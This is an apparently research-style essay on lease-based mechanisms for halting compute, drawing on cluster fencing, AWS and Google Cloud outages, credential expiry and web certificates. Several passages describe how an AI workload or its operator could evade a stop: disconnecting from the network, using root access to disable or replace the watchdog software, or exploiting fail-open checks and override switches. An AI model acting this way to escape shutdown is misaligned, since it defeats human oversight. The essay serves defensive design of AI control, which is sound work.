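Badly chosen timeouts can also cause repeated resets. If Pacemaker allows less time for fencing than SBD needs to deliver its message, the fencing request never succeeds and the cluster keeps trying, which Debian's manual calls a fencing loop. SBD tries to detect the mistake and lengthen Pacemaker's limit, because changing an administrator's setting is considered better than failing to fence.

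The worst false stop would come from a fault that cut every node off from all the others. In a diskless cluster of three, no node would then have a majority, so all three would reset and the service would stop. Kubernetes evicts no pods when the same fault occurs.

### Whether the workload could prevent the stop

Nothing on an isolated Kubernetes node stops its pods when the node's lease lapses. The kubelet could stop them, but the instruction to do so cannot reach it. A program that could control its machine's network connection could therefore avoid eviction by staying disconnected. Its owner could also have set an unlimited wait before eviction from the start.

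In leader election, the lease holder's own software enforces expiry, with a kubelet health check as an optional backup. This works when the program's developers want it to step down. A program written to ignore an expired lease would keep running unless the health check caught it, and that check relies on information from the same program.

Only SBD puts the final step in hardware, so an ordinary database or web server cannot prevent the reset by crashing, freezing or ignoring a message. Linux also offers a software watchdog called softdog, but it cannot restart a machine whose processors are all stuck. ClusterLabs advises against using softdog for real services because it depends on a working operating system.

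A workload with root access, which gives full control of the operating system, could defeat even the hardware version. It could stop SBD or configure it to use no watchdog. Some watchdogs can be set to stay armed once started, but the workload could take SBD's place and keep refreshing the timer. SBD's developers built it to deal with faulty machines, and its protection depends on the cooperation of whoever has root access.

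A reset also stops the work only on that machine, and perhaps only briefly. By default, SBD starts again after the reboot even if the cluster had fenced the node, although administrators can require someone to clear the node first. Pacemaker may already have restarted the service on another machine. To stop a whole workload with watchdogs, an authority would need one on every machine that could run it. The software that refreshes the watchdogs would have to do so only while the authority kept renewing permission, and the workload would have to be unable to tamper with that software.

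## Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a database failure in Amazon's cloud caused many leases on its physical servers to lapse. Customers' programs on those servers kept running, but the servers could not accept new ones for hours. Restoring the leases took longer than repairing the database because so many servers needed new leases at the same time.

The fault occurred in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, an article for software engineers, reports that it lasted about 14 hours and disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Slack. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), gives all times in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

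### How the database became unreachable

The leases depended on DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses to run its own systems. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, so AWS automates their DNS entries. One program produces a series of plans for dividing traffic among the load balancers. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

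The copies take turns using a lock that works like a lease. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, describes it in a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The copy that takes the lock writes its machine's name and an expiry time into a DNS record, and the others wait and try again.

On 19 October, one copy failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell behind. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its plan was long out of date. It had checked that the plan was newer than the one in force only once, before it began, so it replaced a newer plan with the old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans at that moment, then deleted the plan that had just been applied, leaving the address pointing to no machines.

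The lock worked, but the software wrongly relied on an earlier check of the plans' ages, like Kleppmann's program that freezes between checking its lease and writing. Comparing the ages again at each update, as a storage server does with fencing tokens, would probably have prevented the outage.

The Enactor could not handle a missing plan, so none of the copies could repair the address. Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on the Enactor. Hundreds of alarms went off, and Howard's team took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 AM, 2 hours and 37 minutes after it failed.

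### What the lapsed leases stopped

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, called instances, which run on physical servers. The DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages those servers and maintains a lease for each one. In the terms used so far, DWFM is the authority and the server is the holder. Every few minutes, DWFM has to contact each server and complete a state check, so that EC2's records match what the server's instances are doing. The check needs DynamoDB, and Gergely adds that DWFM stores the results there.

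| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | DynamoDB becomes unreachable and the state checks start to fail |
| Until 2:24 AM, 20 October | Leases gradually lapse |
| 2:25 AM | DynamoDB returns and DWFM starts to re-establish leases, but cannot keep up |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting DWFM's machines |
| 5:28 AM | Every server in the region has a lease again and some launches succeed |
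| 6:21 AM | A backlog delays the network settings that new instances need |
| 10:36 AM | New instances launch normally again |
| 1:50 PM | EC2 recovers fully, after engineers lift the last limits on requests |

EC2's control plane does not consider a server without a lease when it chooses where to launch an instance. Customers who asked for new instances therefore got an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the servers were there. Instances that were already running "remained healthy", according to AWS, as nothing on the server itself ended them when the lease expired.

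After its lease expired, a server also had to get a new one before its instances could change state, so an order to shut down an instance might have had to wait, just like an order to start one. AWS mentions a backlog of network updates for instances that ended during the outage, but it does not say how many orders failed. If an authority had let these leases lapse to halt an AI workload, the workload would have kept running and might have become harder to shut down by ordinary means.

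AWS deliberately keeps machines that are already running independent of the control plane. It took a similar approach during the outage when it switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation in every region, in case the fault struck elsewhere. This left the other regions' directory entries unchanged. Howard advised engineers to build systems that can "freeze in place" like this.

### Why the leases did not come back

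The leases had lapsed gradually over two and a half hours, but DWFM had to restore them together. AWS says there were so many servers that attempts to establish leases timed out before DWFM could complete them. DWFM then queued further attempts, which added to the delay. The system was busy but made no progress, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse.

AWS has not published the number of servers or the time limits, but an invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose 300,000 servers need a lease, DWFM handles 500 attempts a second in order of arrival, each attempt times out after 300 seconds, and routine renewals use no capacity. If all the attempts start at once, DWFM needs 600 seconds to handle them (300,000 ÷ 500), twice the time limit.

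1. In the first 300 seconds, 150,000 servers get their leases.
2. At 300 seconds, the attempts for the other 150,000 time out. DWFM puts a new attempt for each of them at the back of the queue.
3. The expired attempts are still at the front, and DWFM spends the next 300 seconds on them without granting a lease.
4. At 600 seconds, DWFM reaches the new attempts, which have just timed out too. It queues another 150,000, and the cycle repeats.

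Half the servers would never get a lease, even with DWFM working at full speed. The other half would need another check within minutes to renew theirs, and if those checks joined the same queue, their leases could lapse too.

Restarting DWFM empties the queue. In the example, a restart at 600 seconds would remove the expired attempts, and DWFM could then process the remaining 150,000 servers just within the time limit. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures before they began the restarts at 4:14 AM. All the servers had leases 74 minutes later.

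Researchers call this type of breakdown a metastable failure, meaning one that continues after the event that triggered it has ended. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), four of whose six authors work at AWS, simulates a small case. The server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for a reply and retry up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

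The retries kept the queue full. The server handles 10 requests a second, so a new request with 90 ahead of it waits 9 seconds, and its client is likely to give up and send another. Without retries, the server's spare capacity of 0.5 requests a second would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds. In another run, the researchers cut the load to 8 requests a second after the spike, and the queue soon cleared. This supports the AWS engineers' decision to limit incoming work, although DWFM is far more complicated than the simulated server.

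### The outage of 2015

Ten years earlier, a similar overload had hit DynamoDB, where servers that missed a renewal did stop work. Its storage servers regularly ask a central metadata service to confirm which parts of customers' tables they should hold. A server that gets no answer in time stops accepting customers' requests and asks again.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a disruption on 20 September 2015. At 2:19 AM, a brief network fault led many storage servers to request their assignments at once. The assignments had grown much longer as customers adopted a new feature, and the metadata service could not send all of them in time. Servers that did not receive them stopped serving customers and kept retrying. The extra load then delayed routine renewals by servers that the network fault had not affected, and many of those stopped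 too. The failure rate for customers' requests settled at about 55%.

Engineers tried to add capacity, but the metadata service was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 AM they decided to pause requests to it, which let it accept the new capacity. DynamoDB was working again for most customers by 7:10 AM, almost five hours after the brief network fault.

In 2025, customers' existing instances kept running while DWFM was slow to restore the leases. The storage servers in the 2015 outage did not keep working without a renewal, so the queue for renewals prolonged the outage for everyone who used them. A lease that halts AI work when it expires would carry the same risk. After an accidental outage, all the halted machines would request renewal at once, and the false stop could continue long after the authority had come back.

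### Preventing a collapse

Staggering the attempts is one way to prevent a collapse. If DWFM spread the 300,000 attempts in the example evenly over 900 seconds, it would handle about 333 a second and no long queue would form. Random delays can spread the attempts out, and so can exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failure.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. After a surge, clients that retried every four steps could overwhelm it permanently, because it wasted capacity on retries of requests it had already answered while new requests waited behind them. Exponential backoff prevented the failure but made clients wait longer. Putting original requests in a separate queue and handling them first prevented it without the longer waits. With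 leases, many retries come from servers that still need a lease, so it would be better to discard expired attempts than to put retries last. In the example, DWFM would then finish in 600 seconds.

A limit on the queue can also guarantee that accepted work finishes on time. If DWFM turned away new attempts whenever 100,000 were waiting, no accepted attempt would wait longer than 200 seconds. Rejected attempts would have to be retried later, but they would not use capacity in the meantime.

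AWS announced some of these remedies. It said it would add tests of DWFM's recovery process to its existing large-scale tests, and would limit the work entering the EC2 systems that pass on data such as network settings, based on the length of their queues. It did not announce staggered attempts or a queue limit for DWFM itself. After the 2015 outage, AWS had made the storage servers request their assignments less often and allowed more time for each response. It also added capacity and planned to split the metadata service into many parts, so that a failure in one would affect only some of the servers.

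AWS had also repaired the DNS fault worldwide by 28 October, but this removed only one possible trigger. Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Marc's Blog (2021), consider the feedback loop the root cause of a metastable failure because many different events can set it off. Any long interruption to DWFM's state checks could leave it with the same number of leases to restore.

Tests would not catch every fault either. After the outage, Howard's team built a mathematical model of the DNS system and found that the original design was sound. Later changes to the code had introduced the error. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that modelling the design at the start would therefore not have caught it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues that companies also need manual controls and staff who know when to use them,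 because large outages tend to involve unexpected failures.

### Running services that stopped anyway

The lapsed leases did not directly stop any instances, but the shortage of new ones affected running services. The worst effect was on Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets. A Redshift cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, whose credentials expire unless refreshed. When a node's credentials expire, Redshift automatically replaces the machine with a new EC2 instance.

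This is a reasonable way to deal with one faulty machine, but during the outage EC2 could not supply the new instances, so the replacements could not finish. The affected clusters were stuck in a "modifying" state and could not process customers' queries. Most of Redshift had recovered by 2:21 AM on 20 October, but these clusters had not. At 6:45 AM engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing, and at 2:46 PM replacement instances began to launch. AWS restored the last of the clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB recovered.

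The expiry of credentials interrupted work already under way because it triggered a repair that depended on the same failed control plane. Redshift could have avoided some of the harm by confirming that a new instance was available before taking a cluster out of service. AWS does not say whether nodes with expired credentials could still have answered queries.

For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries if they signed in through IAM, AWS's system for managing users and permissions. Redshift was looking up their user groups through IAM in Northern Virginia, even for clusters elsewhere. Customers outside Northern Virginia who used accounts stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

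Health checks also took working machines out of service. AWS's Network Load Balancer sends traffic only to machines that pass these checks. On the morning of 20 October, it began using new instances before their network settings had arrived, so working machines repeatedly failed checks, were removed and then returned. This overloaded the checking system, which then took capacity out of service in whole zones. From 7:04 AM, the failed checks also caused AWS's automation to shut down instances that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs. Engineers switched off the automatic removal of zones at 9:36 AM. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way, much as Kubernetes slows evictions when many nodes stop reporting.

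## Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 and checks that fail open

Four months before Amazon's outage, a faulty policy record crashed the service that checks requests to Google's cloud. Customers' machines kept running, but many programs could not get responses from Google's services for up to three hours. Google then promised to let requests through when such a check fails. This is sensible for a check on how much a customer uses, but it would defeat a check meant to halt work.

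### What Service Control checks

Programs use Google's cloud through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests a service accepts, such as a request to read a file or start a machine. A system called Service Control decides whether each request may go ahead. According to Google Cloud's *Admission Control*, a service should consult Service Control whenever a request arrives. It can check who sent the request, whether they have permission, and whether they have a billing problem or a finding of abuse against them. It also enforces quotas, which limit how much a customer may use.

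In its developer documentation, Google Cloud advises services to reuse the result of a check for 60 seconds where they can, so a stored result works much like a 60-second lease. Policy changes also take about 60 seconds to reach Service Control, so a customer might keep access for about two minutes after Google withdraws it.

If Service Control returns an error, services should rely on the stored result for much longer to avoid an outage. The rule for quotas is stricter, and a program that asks for quota must fail open if the server breaks down or does not answer in time. Google may send such errors on purpose so that no program comes to depend on the quota check, much as it deliberately takes Chubby down.

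### The failure of 12 June 2025

Google added new quota checks to Service Control on 29 May, according to its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full. Engineers released the code one region at a time to catch faults before they spread. But the faulty part, which Hochstein compares to a land mine in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release.

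At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update put a policy record with blank fields into Service Control's database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the record to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a value that the record lacked, and Service Control crashed. It then entered a crash loop, reading the same record and crashing again each time it restarted. Every region had its own Service Control and database, but this gave no protection because they all held the same code and record.

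Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The new code had a "red button", a switch that turned off the part of the service handling that policy. Engineers had it ready about 25 minutes into the outage and had applied it everywhere by 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read from, much as Amazon's servers later overwhelmed DWFM. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

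Google did not post its first public notice for about an hour, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

Google believes a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the fault stayed hidden for two weeks until a particular policy arrived.

### What stopped and what kept running

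Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, lists the main outage as lasting from 10:49 AM to 1:49 PM. It affected dozens of products, including Cloud Storage, Gmail and Google Meet. A service that runs AI models for customers was the last to recover, at 6:18 PM. Google said that existing streaming and infrastructure resources, which include rented machines, "were not impacted".

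Converlens (2025), a Google Cloud customer, confirmed that its servers and databases stayed up. But Confluent (2025), which runs data-streaming software for other companies, reported that some existing clusters intermittently failed to read or write data, and that queries in Flink, a program for processing data as it arrives, made no progress. Confluent's notice does not give the cause of each failure, but programs that depend on Google's APIs can stall even when their own machines are working. An AI training run might likewise continue until it next had to fetch data or save its progress through one of those APIs.

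ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Google, found that identical requests to Fitbit timed out in some regions, returned errors in others and succeeded elsewhere. Requests to Spotify consistently came back as "unauthorized". ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control survived the faulty record but treated its blank fields as a refusal. This is uncertain, because Google's report mentions only crashes. But a program that received such a reply could not have told whether the permission check had malfunctioned or permission had been deliberately denied.

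### Google's promise to fail open

Congdon (2025) writes in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* that Service Control crashed and failed closed. Google promised to split it into separate modules that fail open, so that it can still serve requests if one check breaks.

Google has not explained why the outage happened despite its rule that programs must fail open on quota errors. One likely reason is that the same program checked both quotas and permissions. When it crashed, services could not safely let requests through, because they had no way to check whether the customer was allowed to make them.

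Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it finished the work. It froze changes to Service Control straight after the outage but gave no dates for the longer-term remedies. In an analysis of the outage, BTW Media calls on Google to publish its progress, along with tests showing that a quota module can fail without affecting other checks. Google did give dates for many of the repairs after a power failure in London in October 2026, listing when engineers had completed them or expected to (Google Cloud, 2026).

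Failing open is a good choice for quotas because the mistakes are small and Google can correct them later. If the check is down for an hour, some customers may use more than their allowance, and Google can bill them for the excess or cap it. Refusing every request for that hour would harm all customers to restrain a few. BTW Media warns against applying the same rule to permissions, since letting strangers read private files could be worse than an outage. It suggests that some checks could instead fall back on the last known valid policy.

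A check meant to halt work has to refuse requests even when it would be convenient to continue. Suppose a public authority suspends the account of a company running a dangerous AI system, and Google's services must check the account before accepting each request. If the check fails open, the company's requests succeed whenever Service Control is down. Anyone who could crash Service Control, or block the connection to it, could bypass the suspension. Falling back on the last valid policy would not help if that policy dated from before the suspension.

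Google also promised to copy global data to its regions gradually, leaving time to detect errors, but this would also slow a deliberate stop. With four stages an hour apart, a suspension would take three hours to reach the last regions. The fast copying that spread the faulty record on 12 June would have spread a valid stop order just as quickly.

Requests to Google's AI services have also failed because a safety check broke. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change reduced the capacity of a filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Customers using the models through Google's cloud received more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. Google attributes the errors to overload, so it may not have chosen to make the filter fail closed, but the effect was a partial false stop across every Gemini model on its cloud.

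Failing open offers no protection when the authority is working but makes the wrong decision. *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reports that Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software, blamed a major outage on Google for wrongly marking its account as suspended. A holder whose permission is wrongly withdrawn needs a quick way to appeal.

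### Amazon's kits and expired credentials

Amazon also prefers systems to keep running, a principle it calls static stability. A system is statically stable if it can carry on without having to make any changes when something it depends on fails. Amazon's rented machines, for example, do this when they lose the control plane. Amazon applies the same principle to expired credentials.

When a program on one of these machines reads a file from Amazon's storage service, it attaches temporary credentials to the request to prove that it has permission. AWS supplies these credentials through the Instance Metadata Service, at an address that programs can reach only from within the machine. The credentials typically last about six hours. According to AWS's support page about expired credentials, AWS replaces them five minutes before they expire.

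Most customers leave this work to a software development kit, code that Amazon publishes for each programming language. The kit fetches the credentials, tracks when they expire and requests new ones in time. If an outage prevents this, the kit can keep using the old ones. In a discussion opened by Roy-Gal-Git (2025), a contributor to the Ruby kit explained that Amazon had added this "static stability" logic for times when the credential service was not refreshing credentials.

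The kit for another language, Rust, shows what Amazon extends. Suppose a program's credentials run from noon to 6 PM:

1. At 5:55 PM, replacements should be available, but the credential service is down.
2. At 6 PM, the credentials expire. The kit moves the expiry time in its own records forward by 10 minutes, logs a warning and keeps attaching the old credentials to requests.
3. When the 10 minutes are nearly over, the kit tries again to get new credentials. If it still receives expired ones, it extends the time again.

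The 10-minute figure comes from AWS's published source code. It was 15 minutes until ysaito1001, a developer of the kit, shortened it and fixed a bug that had extended the time even for credentials that were still valid. AWS's Ruby kit keeps the old credentials and waits a random time between 5 and 6 minutes before trying again. The randomness helps prevent thousands of machines from retrying at the same moment.

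The kit changes only its own record of when the credentials expire. It cannot change the expiry time that AWS set when it issued them. The storage service can still reject the request, as a Chubby-aware file server can reject an old sequencer. AWS has a support page about the errors that customers get when their machines send expired credentials. The extension helps only if the receiving service accepts the old credentials, perhaps because AWS knows that nobody can refresh them. If the service rejects them, the program is little worse off than if it had not sent the request.

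The service receiving the request therefore enforces expiry, while the holder's own software merely stops blocking its own requests. This is more reliable than depending on the holder, but it applies only to requests. A program that needs nothing from Amazon's other services can compute for as long as its machine runs, whatever the state of its credentials.

Withholding credentials would also be a slow way to stop a program that does need them. If AWS stopped issuing them, a program would have between 5 minutes and 6 hours left, depending on when it last received some. And if the receiving services accepted expired credentials whenever the issuer seemed to be down, the issuer could not stop a program by ceasing to respond, because that would look like an outage. It would have to send an explicit refusal, which, like any stop order, works only if it arrives.

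### When it is safer to continue

Operators have a strong case for letting work continue when the authority fails, if its failures are accidents. Suppose an authority is down for 3 hours a year, at times unrelated to any need to stop work. About one emergency in 2,900 would fall during an outage (8,760 hours in a year ÷ 3). A check that failed open would almost always be working when needed, and it would spare every holder a 3-hour halt each year.

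The calculation no longer holds if the outage and the emergency have a common cause. A large cyberattack might both disable the authority and create the need to stop. A company or an AI agent might also cut its own connection to keep working, and a check that fails open would then let it continue when it should stop. So whether a halting check can safely fail open depends mainly on who could interrupt contact with the authority, and much less on how often the authority breaks down by itself.

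If a lease lasted 8 hours and its holder renewed it every 4, the holder would always have enough time left to outlast the main outage of June 2025. But refusing renewal would take between 4 and 8 hours to stop the holder, which is too slow for an AI system that is already attacking other computers.

Operators would also face pressure to lengthen a lease's term after every false stop. BTW Media recounts an outage on 2 June 2019, when Google's automation mistakenly shut down the control plane for its network in several places. The network ran without it for several minutes, then withdrew routes between the affected locations, and some regions became unreachable. One of Google's remedies was to let the network run longer without its control plane. That change has little downside for a network, but the same change to a halting lease would delay every later stop.

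Google ended the crash loop in June 2025 by using a "red button" to bypass the broken quota check. Engineers would want a similar switch for a check that halts machines when permission isn't renewed, since a fault in it could otherwise keep thousands of them idle. But if the company running the AI system controlled that switch, it could also use it to keep the system running after a deliberate refusal to renew.

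## Web certificates that expire in days

A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser verify that it has reached the real website. Every certificate has an expiry date, and its issuer can also revoke it earlier, so the web has tried both ways of withdrawing permission on a very large scale. Browsers have reliably enforced expiry but have often ignored revocation. The industry is now shortening certificates' lifetimes, in some cases to less than a week.

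Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the site's address, for instance by asking them to place a particular file on the site. The certificate contains the site's name, a public key, the expiry date and the authority's signature. The site's server keeps a matching private key secret. When a browser connects, it checks the name, date and signature, and the server proves that it has the private key.

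A thief who copies the private key can pass the same test. If the thief can also redirect a victim's traffic, perhaps by running the wifi network in a café, they can pose as the site and read the victim's password. The site's owner can get a new certificate with a new key, but the old certificate stays valid until it expires unless the authority revokes it and browsers act on the revocation.

### Two ways to revoke a certificate

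An authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. Browsers download the list and check certificates against it, but the list can be long and a browser's copy can be out of date. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead requests the status of one certificate, and the authority sends a signed reply.

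OCSP was slow because a page that loads content from dozens of addresses could need dozens of queries, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Each query also revealed to the certificate authority which site somebody was visiting. The Forum is a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers that sets rules for web certificates.

The worst weakness lay in what browsers did when no answer came. They usually accepted the certificate, so the check failed open. Otherwise, an outage at one authority could have made all its customers' sites unreachable, and the login page of a hotel's wifi network might not have loaded for guests who were not yet online. But failing open also helped the thief in the café:

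1. The victim's browser connects to the thief's server, which presents the site's genuine certificate and uses the stolen key.
2. The browser sends an OCSP query to the authority, which has already revoked the certificate.
3. The thief blocks the query. They could not forge a reply without the authority's signature, but they don't need to.
4. The browser gives up waiting and accepts the certificate.

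Anyone who could redirect a victim's traffic in this way could usually also block the query, so the check was weakest against the people it was meant to stop. In *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Helme recalls detailing the failings of revocation in 2017 and returning to them in 2020, while OCSP stayed in use.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other authority, has since abandoned OCSP. Its *Intent to End OCSP Service* gives privacy as the main reason. Aas (2025) announced the shutdown on 6 August 2025 in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, and Let's Encrypt now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. It had stopped putting the OCSP address in new certificates more than 90 days earlier, so every certificate with the address had expired before the service closed.

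### Two mass revocations in October 2026

Revocation works better when the browser's maker delivers the list. On 17 October 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received a report that private keys had leaked from eMudhra, a certificate authority. The keys belonged to eight intermediate certificates, which an authority uses to sign other certificates, so an attacker could have issued certificates for sites they did not control. Jackson explains in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla blocked all eight 2 hours and 53 minutes after the first report, using OneCRL, a list it sends to Firefox automatically.

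Firefox keeps its own copy of OneCRL, so a thief would have to stop the browser from receiving the update, and could not defeat the list just by blocking a query when the victim connects. Some other software relies on Mozilla's choice of trusted authorities but does not receive OneCRL. To protect its users, Mozilla withdrew trust three days later from the root certificate behind the eight intermediates. Jackson advised that software needed no change if it reliably checked for revocation and failed closed.

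Short-lived website certificates would have helped little at eMudhra, because someone who has an authority's signing key can issue a new certificate whenever the last one expires. A thief with the key that signs AI chips' licences could issue new licences in the same way.

Authorities can also take a long time to revoke certificates. Under the Forum's rules, an authority should revoke a wrongly issued certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days. GoDaddy, a certificate authority, reported in Mozilla's public incident tracker that it had found 404,607 certificates that did not match its published documentation. By the deadline on 18 October 2026, it had revoked 170,566 of them, or 42%, and was still arranging replacements with customers, including government, financial and health services.

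Some browsers did act on these revocations. The Russian news report *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) describes warnings on government and other sites, even though no attacker was involved. A mistake in the certificate authority's paperwork had led to a false stop for those sites.

The deadline does not apply to short-lived certificates. The Forum first defined these as lasting up to 10 days and later reduced the limit to 7.

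### The move to shorter lifetimes

The Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days, and in April of that year its members voted to cut it to 47 in three steps. Among the authorities, 25 voted in favour, none voted against and 5 abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which voted as browser makers, all supported the change. DigiCert's *How the 199-day limit affects reissues, duplicates, and renewals* lists the dates:

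| Date of issue | Longest lifetime allowed |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Certificates issued before each date keep their original expiry, as Stanford University tells its staff. A 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 therefore remains valid until mid-April 2027.

The CA/Browser Forum based its case partly on the failure of revocation, which works only if several parties act in time. By comparison, it called expiry dates and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". It gave no measurements, but the way browsers check expiry supports the claim. A browser compares the certificate's date with its own clock and needs no message from anyone, so a thief gains nothing by blocking the connection to the certificate authority. The browser can still make a mistake if its clock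 is wrong, as Gray and Cheriton's workstations could.

The ballot also cuts how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site, from 398 days to 10. A short certificate term does less good if the authority renews without checking again. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate 398 days after its last check, so someone who had sold a web address could hold a valid certificate for it up to 796 days after last proving control. The final rules will reduce that maximum to 57 days.

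TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, considered the last step, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. It warned in a voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, that sites that fail to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections. Browsers show only a mild warning for a site with no certificate but a much more alarming one for a site with an expired certificate. An operator may therefore choose to have no certificate rather than risk missing a renewal. Any lease has this problem if its holders lose little by going without it.

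Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the Forum requires. Its default lifetime was 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and to 45 days on 16 February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*).

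Site owners can already choose much shorter certificates. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours, or 6 days and 16 hours (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). It told Help Net Security that it had no plan to make them the default (*Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*). Helme notes that Google's certificate authority also offers six-day certificates (*Blink and you'll miss them*).

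### How long a stolen key stays useful

If a thief copies a site's private key just after the authority issues the certificate, and browsers ignore revocation, the thief can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. That limit is 398 days or 47 days for certificates with those lifetimes, and 160 hours for a six-day certificate. The shortest lifetime cuts the maximum exposure by a factor of about 60 compared with the longest (398 × 24 ÷ 160).

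Renewing a certificate early does not shorten the time a thief can use a stolen key, because the old certificate remains valid after the owner installs a new one. If the owner of a 47-day certificate replaces it on day 31, a thief who copied the old key on day 30 can still use it for 17 days.

These limits also assume that the owner creates a new key at each renewal. If the owner keeps the old key, the stolen copy will work with the new certificate too. A thief who controls the server can pass the authority's check and get new certificates in the site's name, so expiry gives no protection until the owner regains control.

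Even a certificate that expires in 160 hours gives a thief a long time to collect passwords. Mozilla blocked the eMudhra certificates in less than three hours, so pushing a list of blocked certificates to browsers can stop misuse much sooner than waiting for expiry, though expiry still limits the damage wherever the list doesn't reach.

### When a certificate expires by accident

At 4:30 AM on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in the Ericsson software that O2, a British mobile network, used to keep track of phones as they moved around its network, and the software failed. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom on its investigation, says the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that used its network. At times people could not use mobile data, make calls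 or receive messages. Daffron and Quantrill (2018), in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*, report affected users in more than 11 countries, including Japan.

Ericsson's developers had hardcoded the certificate into the software, and O2 did not know it was there and had no reason to renew it. O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes, but finding a working fix took about 12 hours. Engineers then restored services in stages so that returning phones would not overload the network, a danger similar to the one that kept Amazon's servers waiting for their leases in 2025. 2G and 3G returned by 9:30 PM, and 4G was fully back at 3:12 the next morning.

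Spare equipment doesn't help when every machine holds the same certificate, because all the copies expire at once. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps, and now asks network companies how they manage expiring certificates.

Similar accidents still seem to happen at large companies. On 31 August 2026, Microsoft 365 customers could not connect Outlook to Microsoft's servers. *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026) attributes this to a certificate that Microsoft had forgotten to renew. Microsoft confirmed an outage, but the article's explanation is an inference from the error messages customers saw.

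### Automatic renewal and what it depends on

Most people would find it impractical to renew a certificate by hand every few days. A program on the server can instead prove control of the site, fetch the new certificate and install it. One such program is Certbot, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. More than 31 million websites use it, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. Certbot renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime remains, or half if the lifetime is under 10 days. If a renewal fails, the program can try again, and staff have time to step in:

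| Lifetime | Renewed after | Renewals a year | Time left to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 265 days | 1.4 | 133 days |
| 47 days | 31 days | 12 | 16 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 110 | 80 hours |

Automated renewal can also fail, because some owners have set their software to renew after a fixed number of days. Renewing every 60 days leaves 30 days to spare with a 90-day certificate and 4 with a 64-day one, but is 15 days too late for a 45-day one. Heaton (2026), in *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February*, reports that the website DevOps Daily found this kind of fault in a test. Current versions of three common programs renewed 64-day certificates around day 42, but some older setups would have renewed them after they expired.

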